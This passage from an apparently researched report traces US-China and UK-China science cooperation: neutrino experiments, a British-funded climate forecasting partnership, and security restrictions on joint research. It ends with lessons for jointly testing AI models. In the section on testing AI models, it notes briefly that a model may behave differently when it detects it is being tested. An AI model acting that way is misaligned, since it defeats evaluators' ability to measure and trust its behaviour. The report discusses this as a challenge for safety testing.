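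The Daya Bay experiment's final paper lists an author from the National University of Defense Technology, a Chinese military university that the US Commerce Department put on a trade blacklist in 2015. In 2019, the department added the power company that had helped fund the experiment to the same list.

Timing probably mattered at least as much as the subject. According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the collaboration formed in 2006 and broke ground in October 2007, so the United States had spent its money and the detectors were in place long before relations became very bad. Ending the experiment early at that point would have wasted the investment and saved little money.

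The successor experiment supports this explanation. The Jiangmen Underground Neutrino Observatory (JUNO), also in Guangdong province, studies the same harmless particles. More than a dozen American institutions took part in Daya Bay, but only one American group remained in JUNO by October 2024, according to *Inside the Underground Lab in China Tasked with Solving a Physics Mystery*, a Reuters report carried by Asharq Al-Awsat. The US Department of Energy had cut off funding for American institutes working on JUNO. Yifang Wang, JUNO's chief scientist, said the department also asked its laboratories around 2018 or 2019 not to cooperate with China, which forced Fermilab, its main particle physics laboratory, to stop working with his institute.

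The department did not respond to Reuters, so this is only one side's account. The department was also building a competing experiment, DUNE, whose cost had risen above $3 billion, so it had an ordinary reason to spend its money elsewhere. But if it did give that instruction to all its laboratories, having a harmless subject was no longer enough to protect a project.

### Particle physics in 2025 and 2026

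JUNO managed without much American help. Its 20,000-tonne detector, 52.5 kilometres from the reactors, began taking data in August 2025. After 59 days it had measured two other properties of neutrinos 1.6 times more precisely than all earlier experiments combined, according to *First measurement of reactor neutrino oscillations at JUNO* (Abusleme, Adam and colleagues, 2025). Three independent analyses gave consistent results. *Nature* published the findings in June 2026, according to ABC News' *Underground detector unveils first major findings about mysterious ghost particles* (2026). JUNO's main goal is to find out which types of neutrino are heaviest, and DUNE is not due to start until around 2030.

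The University of California, Irvine is the only American member on JUNO's first paper. Its physicist J. Pedro Ochoa-Ricoux, who also worked on Daya Bay, was due to lead JUNO's data analysis, so the Americans still had an important role despite their small number. JUNO sends its data to Beijing, Russia, France and Italy at the same time, and all member institutions can use them, so the Americans do not depend on the host for records as they did in Wuhan.

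Irvine's place in JUNO is now in doubt. The US National Science Foundation supports its work on the experiment (UC Irvine, 2025), and in July 2026 the Foundation announced that it would bar researchers it funds from collaborating with organisations on American restricted lists. *US-funded researchers barred from working with blacklisted Chinese entities from 2027* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the ban is to take effect in fiscal year 2027, which began in October. *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions* (Quaggin, 2026) says that the ban replaces case-by-case approval and also covers the organisations' employees. One such organisation, the National University of Defense Technology, is also a member of JUNO. If the Foundation treats membership of the same experiment as collaboration, Irvine may have to leave or find other money.

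A White House proposal would extend the NASA ban to all federally funded research. A temporary funding law delayed the proposal from October to December, according to *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (2026), a summary of a Washington Post story by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. In late November, a temporary funding law was still blocking the proposal, according to AIP's *The Week of Nov 23, 2026* (2026).

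Research with clearer practical value faces pressure even without a formal ban. The Wire China's *China and the U.S. Take Split Approach to Fusion* reports that the Department of Energy discouraged American scientists from attending a major fusion conference and that researchers heard they might lose government funding if they went. Fusion was once as open to foreigners as neutrino physics, but both governments now see it as a strategic technology.

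### What could work for AI models

AI testers could borrow much of Daya Bay's method. An American and a Chinese team could each test the same open-weight model alongside the model they wanted to measure, and report the difference between their scores. A team that was poor at eliciting a model's abilities would probably get low scores for both models, so some of its error would cancel out, as the detectors' shared errors did. The teams could also settle their scoring rules before learning which model had produced which answers. Each government would have a reason to trust the result even if it did not trust the other's testers.

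When comparing AI models, errors would cancel less completely than they did at Daya Bay, where the detectors were almost identical. Instructions that get the best out of one model may do little for another, and a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Results would also be harder to check independently, because a company can change its model or refuse access to it. Theta-13 is the same everywhere, so rival experiments in South Korea and France could check Daya Bay's measurement without anyone's permission.

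The greater difference is that nobody gains a military advantage from knowing theta-13. Both countries could publish the number, the method and the names of everyone involved. They could be nearly as open about a joint measurement of sycophancy. A test of how well a model attacks computer networks would be much harder to share, because a rival could learn from the result alone which model to use for an attack.

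## British research funds and the UK-China climate science partnership

Britain began paying for joint research with China on a large scale in 2014, mostly through the Newton Fund, part of its foreign aid budget. The fund has since closed, but one programme it created, the Climate Science for Service Partnership, is still running. In it, the Met Office, Britain's national weather service, works with Chinese government institutes on seasonal forecasts and the risk of extreme weather. The partnership has lasted longer than the Clean Energy Research Center did, even though relations between London and Beijing were cool for much of that time.

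### Matched money

When David Cameron, then prime minister, met Premier Li Keqiang in December 2013, their governments announced a research fund worth £200 million over five years, with each country paying half. British funding had reached nearly £90 million by 2015, and China had matched all of it (Baker, *Newton in China, two years on*). By the 2020/21 financial year, Britain had spent about £153 million on its programmes with China, according to the UK government's *Newton Fund final evaluation report annexes*. That was the most for any of the Newton Fund's partner countries, ahead of India at £85.5 million.

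The fullest account of what the money paid for is the *Partner Country Case Study* (2022), an evaluation that outside consultants wrote for BEIS, the business department that ran the fund. The consultants counted more than 120 British and 260 Chinese institutions that took part. But they interviewed only 21 people and could not reach some of the main Chinese organisations, so their judgements about China rest heavily on British accounts.

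The two countries chose most projects through joint calls, competitions in which funders from both sides agreed on a topic and invited researchers to apply together. Bournemouth University advertised one call worth up to £16 million for companies and researchers working on energy, healthcare, cities and food. Another, on farming technology, had £12 million of British money and supported 32 research activities. In one of these, Newcastle University and a Chinese agricultural computing centre developed ways to measure crops from satellites and on the ground, so that farmers could use less fertiliser. The project produced a portable crop sensor with more than 150 users in 15 Chinese provinces.

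Three British research councils put £4.5 million into research on antimicrobial resistance, in which bacteria become harder to kill with drugs. Farmers make it worse when they feed antibiotics to healthy animals to make them grow faster. The consultants' interviewees said the joint research had contributed to China's ban on this practice, partly because the leading Chinese researcher already knew the official responsible. That connection probably helped the findings reach the government, but it also makes the effect of the British money hard to judge, since the researcher might have persuaded the official without a foreign partner.

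In December 2017 the British and Chinese governments signed a joint strategy for science and innovation. It was the first such strategy China had drawn up with another country, according to *China-UK Science and Innovation Cooperation Opens a New Chapter* (2018), by China's Ministry of Science and Technology. The strategy covered basic research, bringing new technology to market, and work with other countries on global problems. It also created "Flagship Challenges", larger programmes that each focused on a single subject. The first was farming technology, and in 2018 ministers chose healthy ageing as the next.

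The Newton Fund supported little AI research with China. British aid has to serve the development of poorer countries, and the consultants found that this rule had kept the fund out of AI, advanced manufacturing and basic science, although researchers were keen to work on them. Some Chinese partners were unhappy that Britain had so little money outside the aid budget for such subjects. They also didn't need charity in science, and the consultants warned that talk of "helping" China could seem condescending. The fund therefore offers little precedent for British AI research with China, but because accounting rules caused this gap, it isn't evidence of whether such research would have worked.

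### Two verdicts on value

In *The Newton Fund* (2019), the Independent Commission for Aid Impact (ICAI), which examines British aid spending for Parliament, gave the whole fund an amber-red rating, the second worst of four. ICAI called the fund poorly designed to help the poorest people and estimated that 90 per cent of the money stayed with British institutions. It also found that building ties with countries like China had often been the main reason for the work, and that BEIS had provided little effective oversight.

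A year later the commission found too little progress on its concerns about poverty and tied aid, which is aid the recipient must spend with the donor's own organisations. A parliamentary committee recommended giving the fund no new money until it reformed, as Devex reported in *IDC recommends no new money for Newton Fund until it reforms*.

These are serious faults in an aid programme, but keeping the money at home is an advantage in a research programme between rivals. The British government could audit the universities it paid and did not depend on a Chinese laboratory to account for its grants, which is where the American arrangement in Wuhan failed. Matched funding also meant that the Chinese government had to want a project enough to pay for its own half.

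The fund's final evaluation was more favourable. *Newton Fund Evaluation* (Carden, Barnett and colleagues, 2026) put total spending at £641.7 million between 2014 and 2023, and its executive summary, the UK government's *Newton Fund evaluation*, rated the fund good value for money on the available data. That rating drew on detailed scoring of 50 awards, out of an estimated 5,400 projects across all the partner countries, so it does not establish whether the Chinese part was good value.

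Carden and colleagues' findings about how partnerships worked are more useful here. Partnerships tended to be better managed when both countries funded them, and teams tended to achieve more when some members already knew each other. Links between governments helped researchers get access to official agencies and data. The climate partnership had matched funding and the backing of both governments, but it had to introduce many of its scientists to each other.

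### Pairing the climate scientists

The Met Office signed a memorandum with the China Meteorological Administration in the 1990s and another with the Institute of Atmospheric Physics in Beijing in 2013. These agreements gave senior officials a reason to support joint work, but there was little money for it and few of the scientists had met. The Newton Fund supplied the money in 2014. Britain spent about £7.5 million over seven years on one of the partnership's five areas of work, which turns research into services for users such as city planners. The other four cover monitoring the climate, the global causes of its variation, the East Asian climate, and computer models.

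The partners named Chinese scientists as co-leads, so a British researcher who joined had what one interviewee called an "instant counterpart" and could meet other Chinese researchers through that counterpart. The interviewee thought none of the collaborations would have happened without this arrangement. Chinese scientists could also be principal investigators on Newton Fund projects, which another British aid fund did not allow. Travel was less equal, and some Chinese researchers regretted that their own institute's rules on matched funding prevented long stays in Britain.

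By March 2021 the partners had published more than 350 peer-reviewed papers. Met Office (2025) reports a total of more than 600, and counts over 200 scientists at more than 20 organisations. A programme with this much money can easily produce many papers, and the Met Office is promoting its own work. The rainfall forecasts are a better test of the partnership, because anyone can compare them with the rain that fell.

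### Forecasting rain on the Yangtze

Summer floods in the Yangtze basin can affect millions of people. In late 2015, researchers in the partnership found that the Met Office's seasonal forecasting system could predict variations in the basin's monsoon rainfall with significant skill, according to the Met Office's *Seasonal rainfall forecasting*. These variations are predictable mainly because of El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. A strong El Niño tends to bring heavy rain and flooding to the basin the following summer, and one was under way that winter.

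A seasonal forecast gives the probability that a period of several months will be wetter or drier than usual. It cannot predict whether it will rain on a particular day. The researchers first ran the forecasting system for past years, using only information available at the time, and compared these "hindcasts" with the rain that fell. They then used the relationship between the two to turn each new forecast into probabilities.

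They issued their first trial forecasts in 2016, and *Seasonal forecasts of the summer 2016 Yangtze River basin rainfall* (2017) describes how well they performed. The forecasts correctly predicted heavy rain for May to July well in advance. They also correctly predicted rainfall closer to average for June to August, a period that included an unusually dry August. The second success is more impressive because a forecaster who knew only that a strong El Niño had just occurred would have expected a wet summer, and would probably have missed the difference between the two periods.

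One summer of good forecasts is still weak evidence for a probabilistic method. The hindcasts cover many more years, but researchers who already know what happened can unknowingly tune a method to fit the past. The partners have since improved the service, and by 2020 they could forecast the upper basin separately from the middle and lower basin, with significant skill at least three months ahead.

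It is also unclear how much damage the forecasts prevented, because nobody can know which decisions would have been different in the summer of 2016 without them. The Chinese weather service passed the forecasts to people planning for floods, and the 2017 paper concludes that they added to decision-makers' confidence, which is a modest and believable claim.

### Extreme weather and what each side shared

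The partners also studied how likely extreme weather is and how much climate change has altered the odds. Weather records are a poor guide to rare events, because a flood that happens once in 200 years may not appear in them. Researchers can instead run a climate model many times to simulate thousands of possible seasons, and count how often the rainfall exceeds the record. Britain funded the partnership as aid to China but also benefited at home, because the government used one of the partnership's analysis techniques in a national review of flood resilience.

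The engineering firm Arup received £400,000 to build a tool for assessing climate risks to roads and railways, working with officials in Beijing, Shanghai, Wuhan and Shenzhen. The tool was still a prototype when the consultants examined it in early 2021. One interviewee told them that Shanghai had updated its city plan using the partnership's research. They also saw an email in which the British embassy said that China's national climate centre was using joint research in briefings for the central offices of the government and the Communist Party. An embassy has an interest in reporting success, but few research programmes have such senior readers.

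Each country had something the other lacked. The Chinese institutes gave British researchers access to climate data and regional expertise, which helped the Met Office model the East Asian monsoon. Britain also needed to model the monsoon well for its own forecasts, because errors in one region spread through a global model. The Met Office contributed forecasts from its own system, which the researchers presented to the Chinese weather service in a short written briefing. The service's forecasters could use the predictions without having the software that produced them.

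A British or American institute could share AI safety findings in much the same way, by telling Chinese counterparts what it had found in a model without giving them access to it. But the recipients would have to take more on trust. Chinese forecasters learned within months whether the Met Office's rainfall forecasts were right, whereas a claim that a model will not help someone build a weapon might go untested until someone tried to use it for that.

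### After the Newton Fund

By early 2021 the Chinese funders seemed ready to do more, but British officials could not tell them whether there would be any money. The pandemic and delayed spending reviews had held up decisions on the fund's future. Short contracts had already made it hard for large projects to hire and keep staff. One person told the consultants that academics from the two countries might stay friends, "but they follow the money".

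The Newton Fund's recorded spending ends in 2023. The climate partnership continued by moving to a newer government fund, the International Science Partnerships Fund, according to the Met Office's *Climate Science for Service Partnership (CSSP) China*. The Chinese Academy of Sciences reported that more than 130 scientists attended the partnership's annual workshop in Kunming in November 2024, where they discussed machine learning among other subjects.

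Budgets and aid policy probably did more than security to end the Newton Fund. It closed in every partner country, so suspicion of China cannot have been the main cause, and ICAI and the parliamentary committee criticised it over poverty and oversight. China was also becoming too rich to remain eligible for aid much longer. Security seems to have had more influence on what the governments agreed to do next.

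Science ministers from the two countries are supposed to meet every two years in a joint commission. At its 11th meeting, in Beijing in November 2025, Patrick Vallance for Britain and Chen Jiachang for China limited future joint research to four fields: climate and environment, astronomy and planetary science, health, and agriculture and food. They added that the governments would not support some subjects within those fields, for national security reasons. Their officials had held a workshop the month before to explain each country's laws on data and intellectual property.

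The list in the UK government's *Joint statement from the 11th UK and China Joint Commission Meeting* (2025) does not include AI. The ministers did not mention the 2017 strategy or its aim of jointly bringing technology to market. They discussed a new Flagship Challenge on climate research but announced no sum of money for it. By 2025, Britain was also screening exports, visas and investment for security risks.

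### Ministers' promises in 2026

Keir Starmer visited Beijing as prime minister in January 2026. *Outcomes of the Prime Minister's Visit to China* (2026), a letter from the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, lists ten agreements from the trip, including one on health and one on food safety, but none on science or AI. The UK government's factsheet, *Prime Minister visit to China* (2026), describes the package as not legally binding. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, asked whether ministers would publish the texts, after Politico suggested that neither government intended to. According to *Starmer's China visit yields long list of positive outcomes* (Zhang, 2026), a report in the state newspaper China Daily, the two countries also agreed to set up a high-level partnership on climate and nature and to resume a security dialogue.

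AI came up more directly in June, when Yvette Cooper, then foreign secretary, visited Beijing and Shenzhen. The UK government's *Foreign Secretary completes landmark trip to China and India* reports that she pushed for international standards and cooperation on AI safety and security. *Han Zheng Meets with UK Foreign Secretary Yvette Cooper* (2026), the Chinese account of her meeting with the vice president, was published by the Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone. It reports that she named AI as an area of common interest, alongside trade and climate change, but doesn't mention safety. The two accounts may describe different meetings, and neither mentions a joint project.

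A new British government took office that summer and promised continuity. In July its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, that Britain wanted to broaden cooperation in areas such as climate change, according to Xinhua's *Chinese FM urges Britain to avoid imposing security implications* (2026). Wang urged Britain not to treat economic and trade matters as security issues. The two sides evidently still disagree about where security restrictions should stop, and AI would clearly be part of that dispute.

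The most concrete agreement that covers AI is about education. After talks in Beijing in late November, the two education ministers signed a five-year framework that covers schools, universities, and digital and AI education. EconoTimes' *UK and China Sign Five-Year Education Framework Covering Schools and AI* (2026) reports that a joint committee will choose priorities and examine protections for data and intellectual property. The committee can consider adding areas of cooperation, so it could in principle take up AI safety. But an education ministry has no advanced models to test and little reason to start such work.

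### Britain's room for manoeuvre

Britain moved a programme with China to a new budget when the old one closed, whereas the US-China Clean Energy Research Center got no third phase. Britain also held a ministerial meeting in late 2025 to plan more joint science with China, when American scientists were losing permission and money to work with China even on neutrinos.

Climate science is a harmless subject, which helped the partnership, but that doesn't explain why it fared better than neutrino research, which is also harmless. Britain's political system is probably part of the explanation. A British government with a majority in Parliament can usually protect a small research programme, while the US Congress can use a spending law to ban an agency from working with China, as it did with NASA. Britain is also not competing with China to be the leading power, which makes contact less politically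 difficult. It was able to invite China to its 2023 AI summit despite objections at home.

British ministers would have less freedom to cooperate with China on AI than they had on climate science. The Met Office runs its own forecasting system and could decide what to share. Britain's AI institute does much of its most important testing on models owned by American companies, so it would need their consent to share details of that work, and probably the US government's goodwill.

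## Security rules that closed or narrowed cooperation

Many of the American programmes described so far rested on one broad, permissive agreement, which Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed in Washington on 31 January 1979. Most of the later limits on cooperation came from outside it, through spending laws, prosecutions, export controls and the conditions that agencies attach to grants.

### The 1979 agreement

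The *U.S.-China Agreement on Scientific and Technological Exchange, Jan. 31, 1979* (USC US-China Institute) covers agriculture, energy, space, health, environment, earth sciences and engineering, and lets the two governments add other fields. It permits exchanges of scholars and students, joint research and testing, and joint courses. Both governments promised to encourage contacts between universities as well as between their own agencies. But the agreement does not oblige anyone to start or fund a project, and it makes all cooperation subject to each country's laws. Either government can therefore restrict joint research heavily without breaching the agreement, as both have done.

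The U.S.-China science and technology agreement lasts five years at a time. About 30 protocols between agencies and 40 further agreements fall under it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024). The 21st Century China Center's *From Collaboration to Controversy* argues that American leaders had many of today's worries from the beginning, but in the early decades none of them suggested letting the agreement expire.

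The US-China science and technology agreement expired briefly in October 2017. The State Department's *Scientific and Technological Cooperation* (2018) records that the two governments signed a six-month extension the following January and backdated it. A full renewal with new terms on intellectual property followed in September 2018. When that ran out in August 2023, the Biden administration extended the agreement by only six months, then by another six, while it negotiated stricter terms. The agreement lapsed on 27 August 2024, and the two sides signed an amended version on 13 December.

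Some Republicans opposed reviving the US-China science and technology agreement. Michael Kratsios, a technology official in Trump's first administration, had supported its 2018 renewal, but in 2023 he wrote that letting it lapse would show Beijing that "the era of accommodating CCP technology theft" was over (quoted in Jamir 2024). In 2025 Kratsios became head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which is responsible for carrying out the agreement on the American side.

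### What the 2024 text covers

The amended agreement covers only work between the two governments, and no longer applies to universities and companies. The State Department says it covers basic research and does not facilitate the development of critical and emerging technologies, which include AI and quantum computing (ABC News, *US updates a science and technology pact with China*). An American official gave earthquake sensor data as an example of what remained (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). American agencies must also clear technological projects with each other in advance (China IPR, *The revised US-China Science and Technology Agreement*, 2025).

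A joint project between government AI institutes would therefore get little help from the agreement unless officials called it basic research. But the agreement does not prohibit such a project, and the two governments could authorise one separately, just as they set up their AI dialogue in September 2026 without amending the 1979 text. Universities lost an official endorsement, but they never needed the agreement to write papers with Chinese colleagues.

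A new annex on data calls for openness and reciprocity, and gives government agencies a way to exchange data if they choose. An official also said the agreement contains an exit clause in case one side fails to comply, Energy Daily reported.

The section on researchers' safety repeats, in the same words, the 1979 agreement's promise to help the other side's people enter and leave the country promptly and reach the places and data they need. CSIS's *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete* presents this promise as a change. The new part is a sentence saying that neither government "should" arbitrarily detain or threaten researchers, or stop them from leaving the country. This is a weak commitment because it says "should" rather than "shall", and it applies only to activities under the agreement. An American academic who visited Beijing to work on AI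 safety would probably not benefit from it.

### The Wolf Amendment and the China Initiative

The first major American restriction was a clause in a 2011 spending law that barred NASA from working bilaterally with China without special permission. Frank Wolf, a Republican congressman who oversaw NASA's funding, added the clause, and Congress has kept it ever since, although the 1979 agreement lists space among its subjects. The clause also covers the White House science office, according to *OMB Proposes Broad Restrictions on International Research* (Zhang, 2026). As a result, that office normally cannot fund scientific cooperation with China, even though it is in charge of it.

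The Wolf Amendment allows projects with several countries, and it allows exceptions for bilateral work. But one analysis that Zhang cites found that the paperwork for an exception discourages NASA's leaders from proposing even useful projects.

In November 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage and trade secret theft. By late 2021, MIT Technology Review had counted 77 known cases against more than 150 defendants. Nearly 90 per cent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and about a quarter had been convicted. In one of the serious cases, a jury convicted Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, of plotting to steal aircraft engine technology from General Electric.

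In many of the academic cases, prosecutors alleged that researchers had failed to disclose Chinese jobs or grants, not that they had stolen secrets. They accused Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, of hiding a post at a Beijing university so that he could receive NASA money despite the Wolf Amendment. The jury could not agree, and a judge acquitted him in September 2021. The Justice Department won a conviction against Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist who had lied about his ties to a Chinese recruitment programme, but dropped its case against Gang Chen of MIT.

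The department ended the initiative in February 2022 after several failed prosecutions and complaints of racial profiling. Its officials denied that prejudice motivated the cases, but accepted that grouping them under one country's name had created a harmful impression. They continued to prosecute espionage. Grant conditions still reflect the concern about hidden ties. Since 2025, the leaders of newer projects funded by the National Science Foundation (NSF) have had to certify every year that they do not belong to any "malign" foreign recruitment programme, according to Marshall University's *NSF Malign Foreign Talent Recruitment Program (MFTRP) Certification Requirements*.

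### Grant conditions in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 the US National Institutes of Health barred institutions in China and five other countries from its restricted databases. The NSF still preferred to judge risks project by project. Mervis (2026), in *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists*, recalls that the NSF's head of research security, Rebecca Keiser, warned in 2024 against being "fixated on achieving zero risk".

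The NSF abandoned that approach in July 2026, when it announced its ban on working with listed organisations. The ban draws on 12 government lists and now threatens American work on the JUNO neutrino experiment. Ohio State University's *NSF announces intent to prohibit funds used on select restricted party lists* explains that it also stops senior researchers from holding a post at a listed organisation or accepting its research money during their grant. Applicants must certify that they comply, and Steptoe's *New NSF policy on collaborations with restricted entities raises significant compliance risks* warns that a breach could lead to a lawsuit for defrauding the government.

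How much the rules restrict cooperation depends on which institutions are listed. In mid-July, 丁香园's *多所中国高校被封杀，将禁止几乎所有科研合作！美国再出新规* (2026), an article on a Chinese medical website, named Sichuan University and Sun Yat-sen University among those affected, but reported that Tsinghua, Peking, Fudan, Shanghai Jiao Tong and Zhejiang universities were not listed as whole institutions. By 1 August the Pentagon had added some of China's most prominent universities to its research security list, according to China Daily's *Pentagon list threatens US science edge* (2026). The July list is therefore not a safe guide for planning a project.

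*正听丨NSF涉华实体禁令严重损害中美科技合作* (胡, 2026), a commentary in a Chinese state newspaper, objects that the lists were never meant to stop research. For example, one Pentagon list, which includes the AI developer Baidu, only keeps companies out of the military's supply chain. This is a fair description of the lists, but a funding agency can set its own conditions. UCSF likewise tells its researchers that the lists carry different legal limits and that sponsors may add more.

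The NSF began applying the restrictions before their planned October start, according to the University of South Alabama's *Research Security*. The final wording may still change. On 4 December, McKenzie (2026) reported in *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions* that the NSF had dropped some of its most controversial proposals on grants but still faced calls to revise its security policies.

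The White House proposal to restrict all federally funded research would go further than the Wolf Amendment because it also covers projects with many countries. A single Chinese member could force Americans out of a large consortium unless a law or a political appointee made an exception. Nearly half a million people and organisations commented on the proposal. Global Times reported that the Washington Post analysed 50,000 of the comments and found about 88 per cent were negative. The temporary block on the rule expires on 11 December 2026, according to AIBS's *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule*.

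Congress is also considering a bill that would bar researchers from working with listed organisations while they hold a federal grant. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, introduced the *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act* (2026) in May. The Senate version defines collaboration broadly enough to include giving a partner access to datasets or software, so an American with a federal grant could break the law by sending a set of AI test questions to a colleague at a listed university.

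### Export controls and publication

American export controls apply to technical knowledge as well as goods. If an engineer in California shows controlled technology to a Chinese citizen, the law normally treats this as an export to China. Since October 2022 the United States has also restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule controlling the parameters of the most powerful closed models, but the Trump administration said in May that it would rescind the rule.

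The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods and technology. The department added Zhipu, a leading Chinese model developer, in January 2025 and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence two months later. A listing does not bar Americans from talking to an organisation's staff or publishing with them.

Most academic work is exempt from these controls as "fundamental research", meaning research that scientists intend to publish and are free to share. The exemption suits a study of sycophancy in a model that anyone can download, but it helps much less with the most sensitive safety work. A team that finds a way to make a model write better cyberattacks may responsibly decide to keep the method secret. The exemption would then no longer cover the method, and the team would have to find out whether it needed a licence before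 sharing it with a Chinese partner.

The White House proposal could also weaken the exemption. Stand Up for Science, which is campaigning against the proposal, argues that limits on foreign partners would disqualify federally funded research from the exemption, because researchers would no longer be free to share their work. The group has an incentive to assume the worst, and no court has tested its interpretation. If the group is right, the grant rule would subject much ordinary science to export licensing.

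### British screening

Britain has no general ban like the Wolf Amendment. It checks individual people and transactions, which leaves more room for research but makes the outcome harder to predict.

The UK's Academic Technology Approval Scheme began in 2007 and at first covered postgraduate students in subjects with possible military uses. In 2021 the government extended it to visiting and employed researchers. Chinese citizens need a certificate before they can start studying or doing research in these subjects, while Americans and citizens of several other allied countries are exempt. The subjects include parts of computer science, so the scheme can affect AI safety groups.

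The government also set up the Research Collaboration Advice Team in 2021. Universities can ask it about a proposed partner, a contract or export rules. The team cannot forbid a project, but few universities would want to have to justify ignoring its advice.

UK ministers can block some deals under the National Security and Investment Act, which came into force in January 2022. The first deal they blocked was the University of Manchester's plan to license its SCAMP-5 and SCAMP-7 vision sensors to Beijing Infinite Vision Technology. These chips process images inside the sensor, which makes them fast enough to be useful in robots and drones. In July 2022 the business secretary, Kwasi Kwarteng, prohibited the licence because the technology could help build military capabilities.

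The order concerned the transfer of intellectual property and did not stop Manchester's engineers from publishing research. A British university could likewise publish an AI safety method with Chinese co-authors and later be barred from licensing the software to a Chinese company.

### China's limits on data and travel

China's rules have also made cooperation harder. Its Data Security Law of 2021 requires a security assessment before organisations send "important" data abroad, and officials have wide discretion over what counts as important. Another law from the same year restricts exports of personal information. In March 2024 the government relaxed the rules for data from academic cooperation, provided that the data contained nothing personal or important. Test scores should usually qualify, but records of real users' conversations with a chatbot, which researchers need to study how people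 come to harm, often would not.

In 2023 China widened its counter-espionage law to cover any documents or data related to national security. This wording is vague, which is a problem for foreigners who collect information about Chinese technology, even from public sources. The authorities can also stop people from leaving the country. TRT Global quotes a specialist who said companies struggle to plan for exit bans because "it's not clear how one becomes a target".

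China also limits its own researchers' travel. Staff at state universities and institutes commonly need their employer's approval to go abroad. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States, partly for fear that they might reveal confidential information. Joint work that depends on long visits, as much of the influenza training did, would therefore be hard to arrange with the people who know most about Chinese models.

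### The security case

The strongest reason for these restrictions is that a scientist cannot tell how a partner's institution will use what it learns. Some Chinese universities do extensive military work. The United States put two of them, Beihang University and Northwestern Polytechnical University, on the Entity List in 2001, long before the present rivalry. A professor there may be sincere about safety and still have no say over what the university or the army does with a joint result. Because AI has so many uses, the American partner may not recognise the military use when the project begins.

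Access has also been unequal. The Congressional Research Service reports that about 124,350 Chinese graduate students were in the United States in 2023, while only 469 American students were in China. China withheld influenza samples from the American government, which also never got the Wuhan laboratory's notebooks. American science is so decentralised that nobody in Washington can easily see what the country is giving away. China's government has much more power to direct its researchers towards gaps in Chinese technology.

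Theft is well documented. Chenguang Gong, an engineer with ties to Chinese recruitment programmes, pleaded guilty in 2025 to stealing more than 3,600 sensitive files intended for military use. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing the company's AI trade secrets for China's benefit. In 2017 American patent officials also found that China had commercialised more than 400 Chinese patents linked to projects under the 1979 agreement, without any benefit to American companies.

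These facts justify caution, but they support some rules better than others. Gong and Ding took secrets from their employers, so a ban on joint university research would not have stopped either of them, though better security inside companies might have. The 400 patents need not involve theft, because the agreement let Chinese partners own some of what they helped to invent. They are better evidence that Americans negotiated poor terms or failed to use their rights. The argument about military universities supports a list of forbidden partners, provided the list separates those universities from institutions whose research is mostly civilian.

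### What the restrictions cost

Chinese scientists became the most frequent foreign co-authors of American researchers in 2015, according to CSIS. A Quincy Institute report cited by 胡 found joint US-China papers fell 20 per cent between 2017 and 2024. The pandemic accounts for part of the drop because it stopped most travel, but it doesn't easily explain why Chinese collaboration with the European Union kept growing.

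CSIS also points to research showing that American scientists did not replace their lost Chinese partners and became less productive in many fields unrelated to security. The sociologist Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 American academics of Chinese descent between late 2021 and early 2022. About 45 per cent of those who had held federal grants said they now wanted to avoid applying for them, and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. People who felt threatened may have been more likely to answer, so the true shares could be lower. Even much lower shares would harm AI safety, because a researcher who leaves takes skills and contacts to China.

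None of these studies measures what the restrictions prevented. Publication counts don't show whether the rules kept secrets from leaking, so the figures establish that the restrictions did harm, but not whether the security benefits justified it.

### What researchers may do now

American and British law still allow an AI safety researcher to talk to a Chinese colleague, and usually to publish with one. The limits depend mainly on who employs the colleague, who funds the work and what the two exchange. Bucknall and colleagues note that academics may have to check partners against sanctions lists and the subject against the Commerce Control List, which lists technologies that need an American export licence.

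| Activity | Researcher in the United States | Researcher in Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a study of an open-weight model | Generally lawful with private money; federal grants may rule out listed partners | Generally lawful; the advice team can assess the partner |
| Host a Chinese researcher | Needs a visa, and an export licence if the visitor will see controlled technology | Needs a visa, and a security certificate in sensitive subjects |
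| Share unpublished model parameters or attack methods | Needs the owner's consent and possibly an export licence | Needs the owner's consent and possibly an export licence |
| License technology to a Chinese company | May need an export licence | May need an export licence; ministers can block the deal |
| Run a joint test between government institutes | Needs a political decision outside the 1979 agreement | Needs a political decision outside the four research fields agreed in 2025 |

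Suppose a researcher at an American university wants to measure sycophancy in an open-weight model with a colleague at Tsinghua. If a private foundation pays and they plan to publish everything, they can probably begin once the university has checked the current lists. They could not use NASA money without special permission. Whether they could use an NSF grant would depend on that grant's conditions and on whether Tsinghua was on one of the 12 lists. A British researcher would face fewer obstacles to the same study, but might lose an American co-author who depended on federal money.

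Universities may well refuse projects that the law allows. Cole Donovan, a former White House science official, told Zhang that he expected universities to limit their foreign involvement and seek federal approval only when they had to. An administrator who approves a harmless sycophancy study gets little credit for it, and could face a federal investigation if the partner's university is added to a list during the project.

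## AI safety contacts with China since 2023

American, British and Chinese officials have been meeting about AI safety since 2023, while the rules on joint research have tightened. They have signed declarations, and in September 2026 the US and China agreed to warn each other about AI incidents. No government has announced a joint model test or a jointly built technical tool with China. Not counting meetings and memoranda, which weren't counted for the older programmes either, official cooperation has so far produced almost nothing. Scientists outside government have produced more, though much of it also consists of statements.

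### Bletchley, Geneva and Lima

Britain invited China to its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, attended, and China signed the Bletchley Declaration with 27 other countries and the European Union. The signatories recognised that the most advanced models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm and promised to work together to understand the risks. On the second day, a smaller group of governments met AI companies to discuss testing models before release, but China did not take part.

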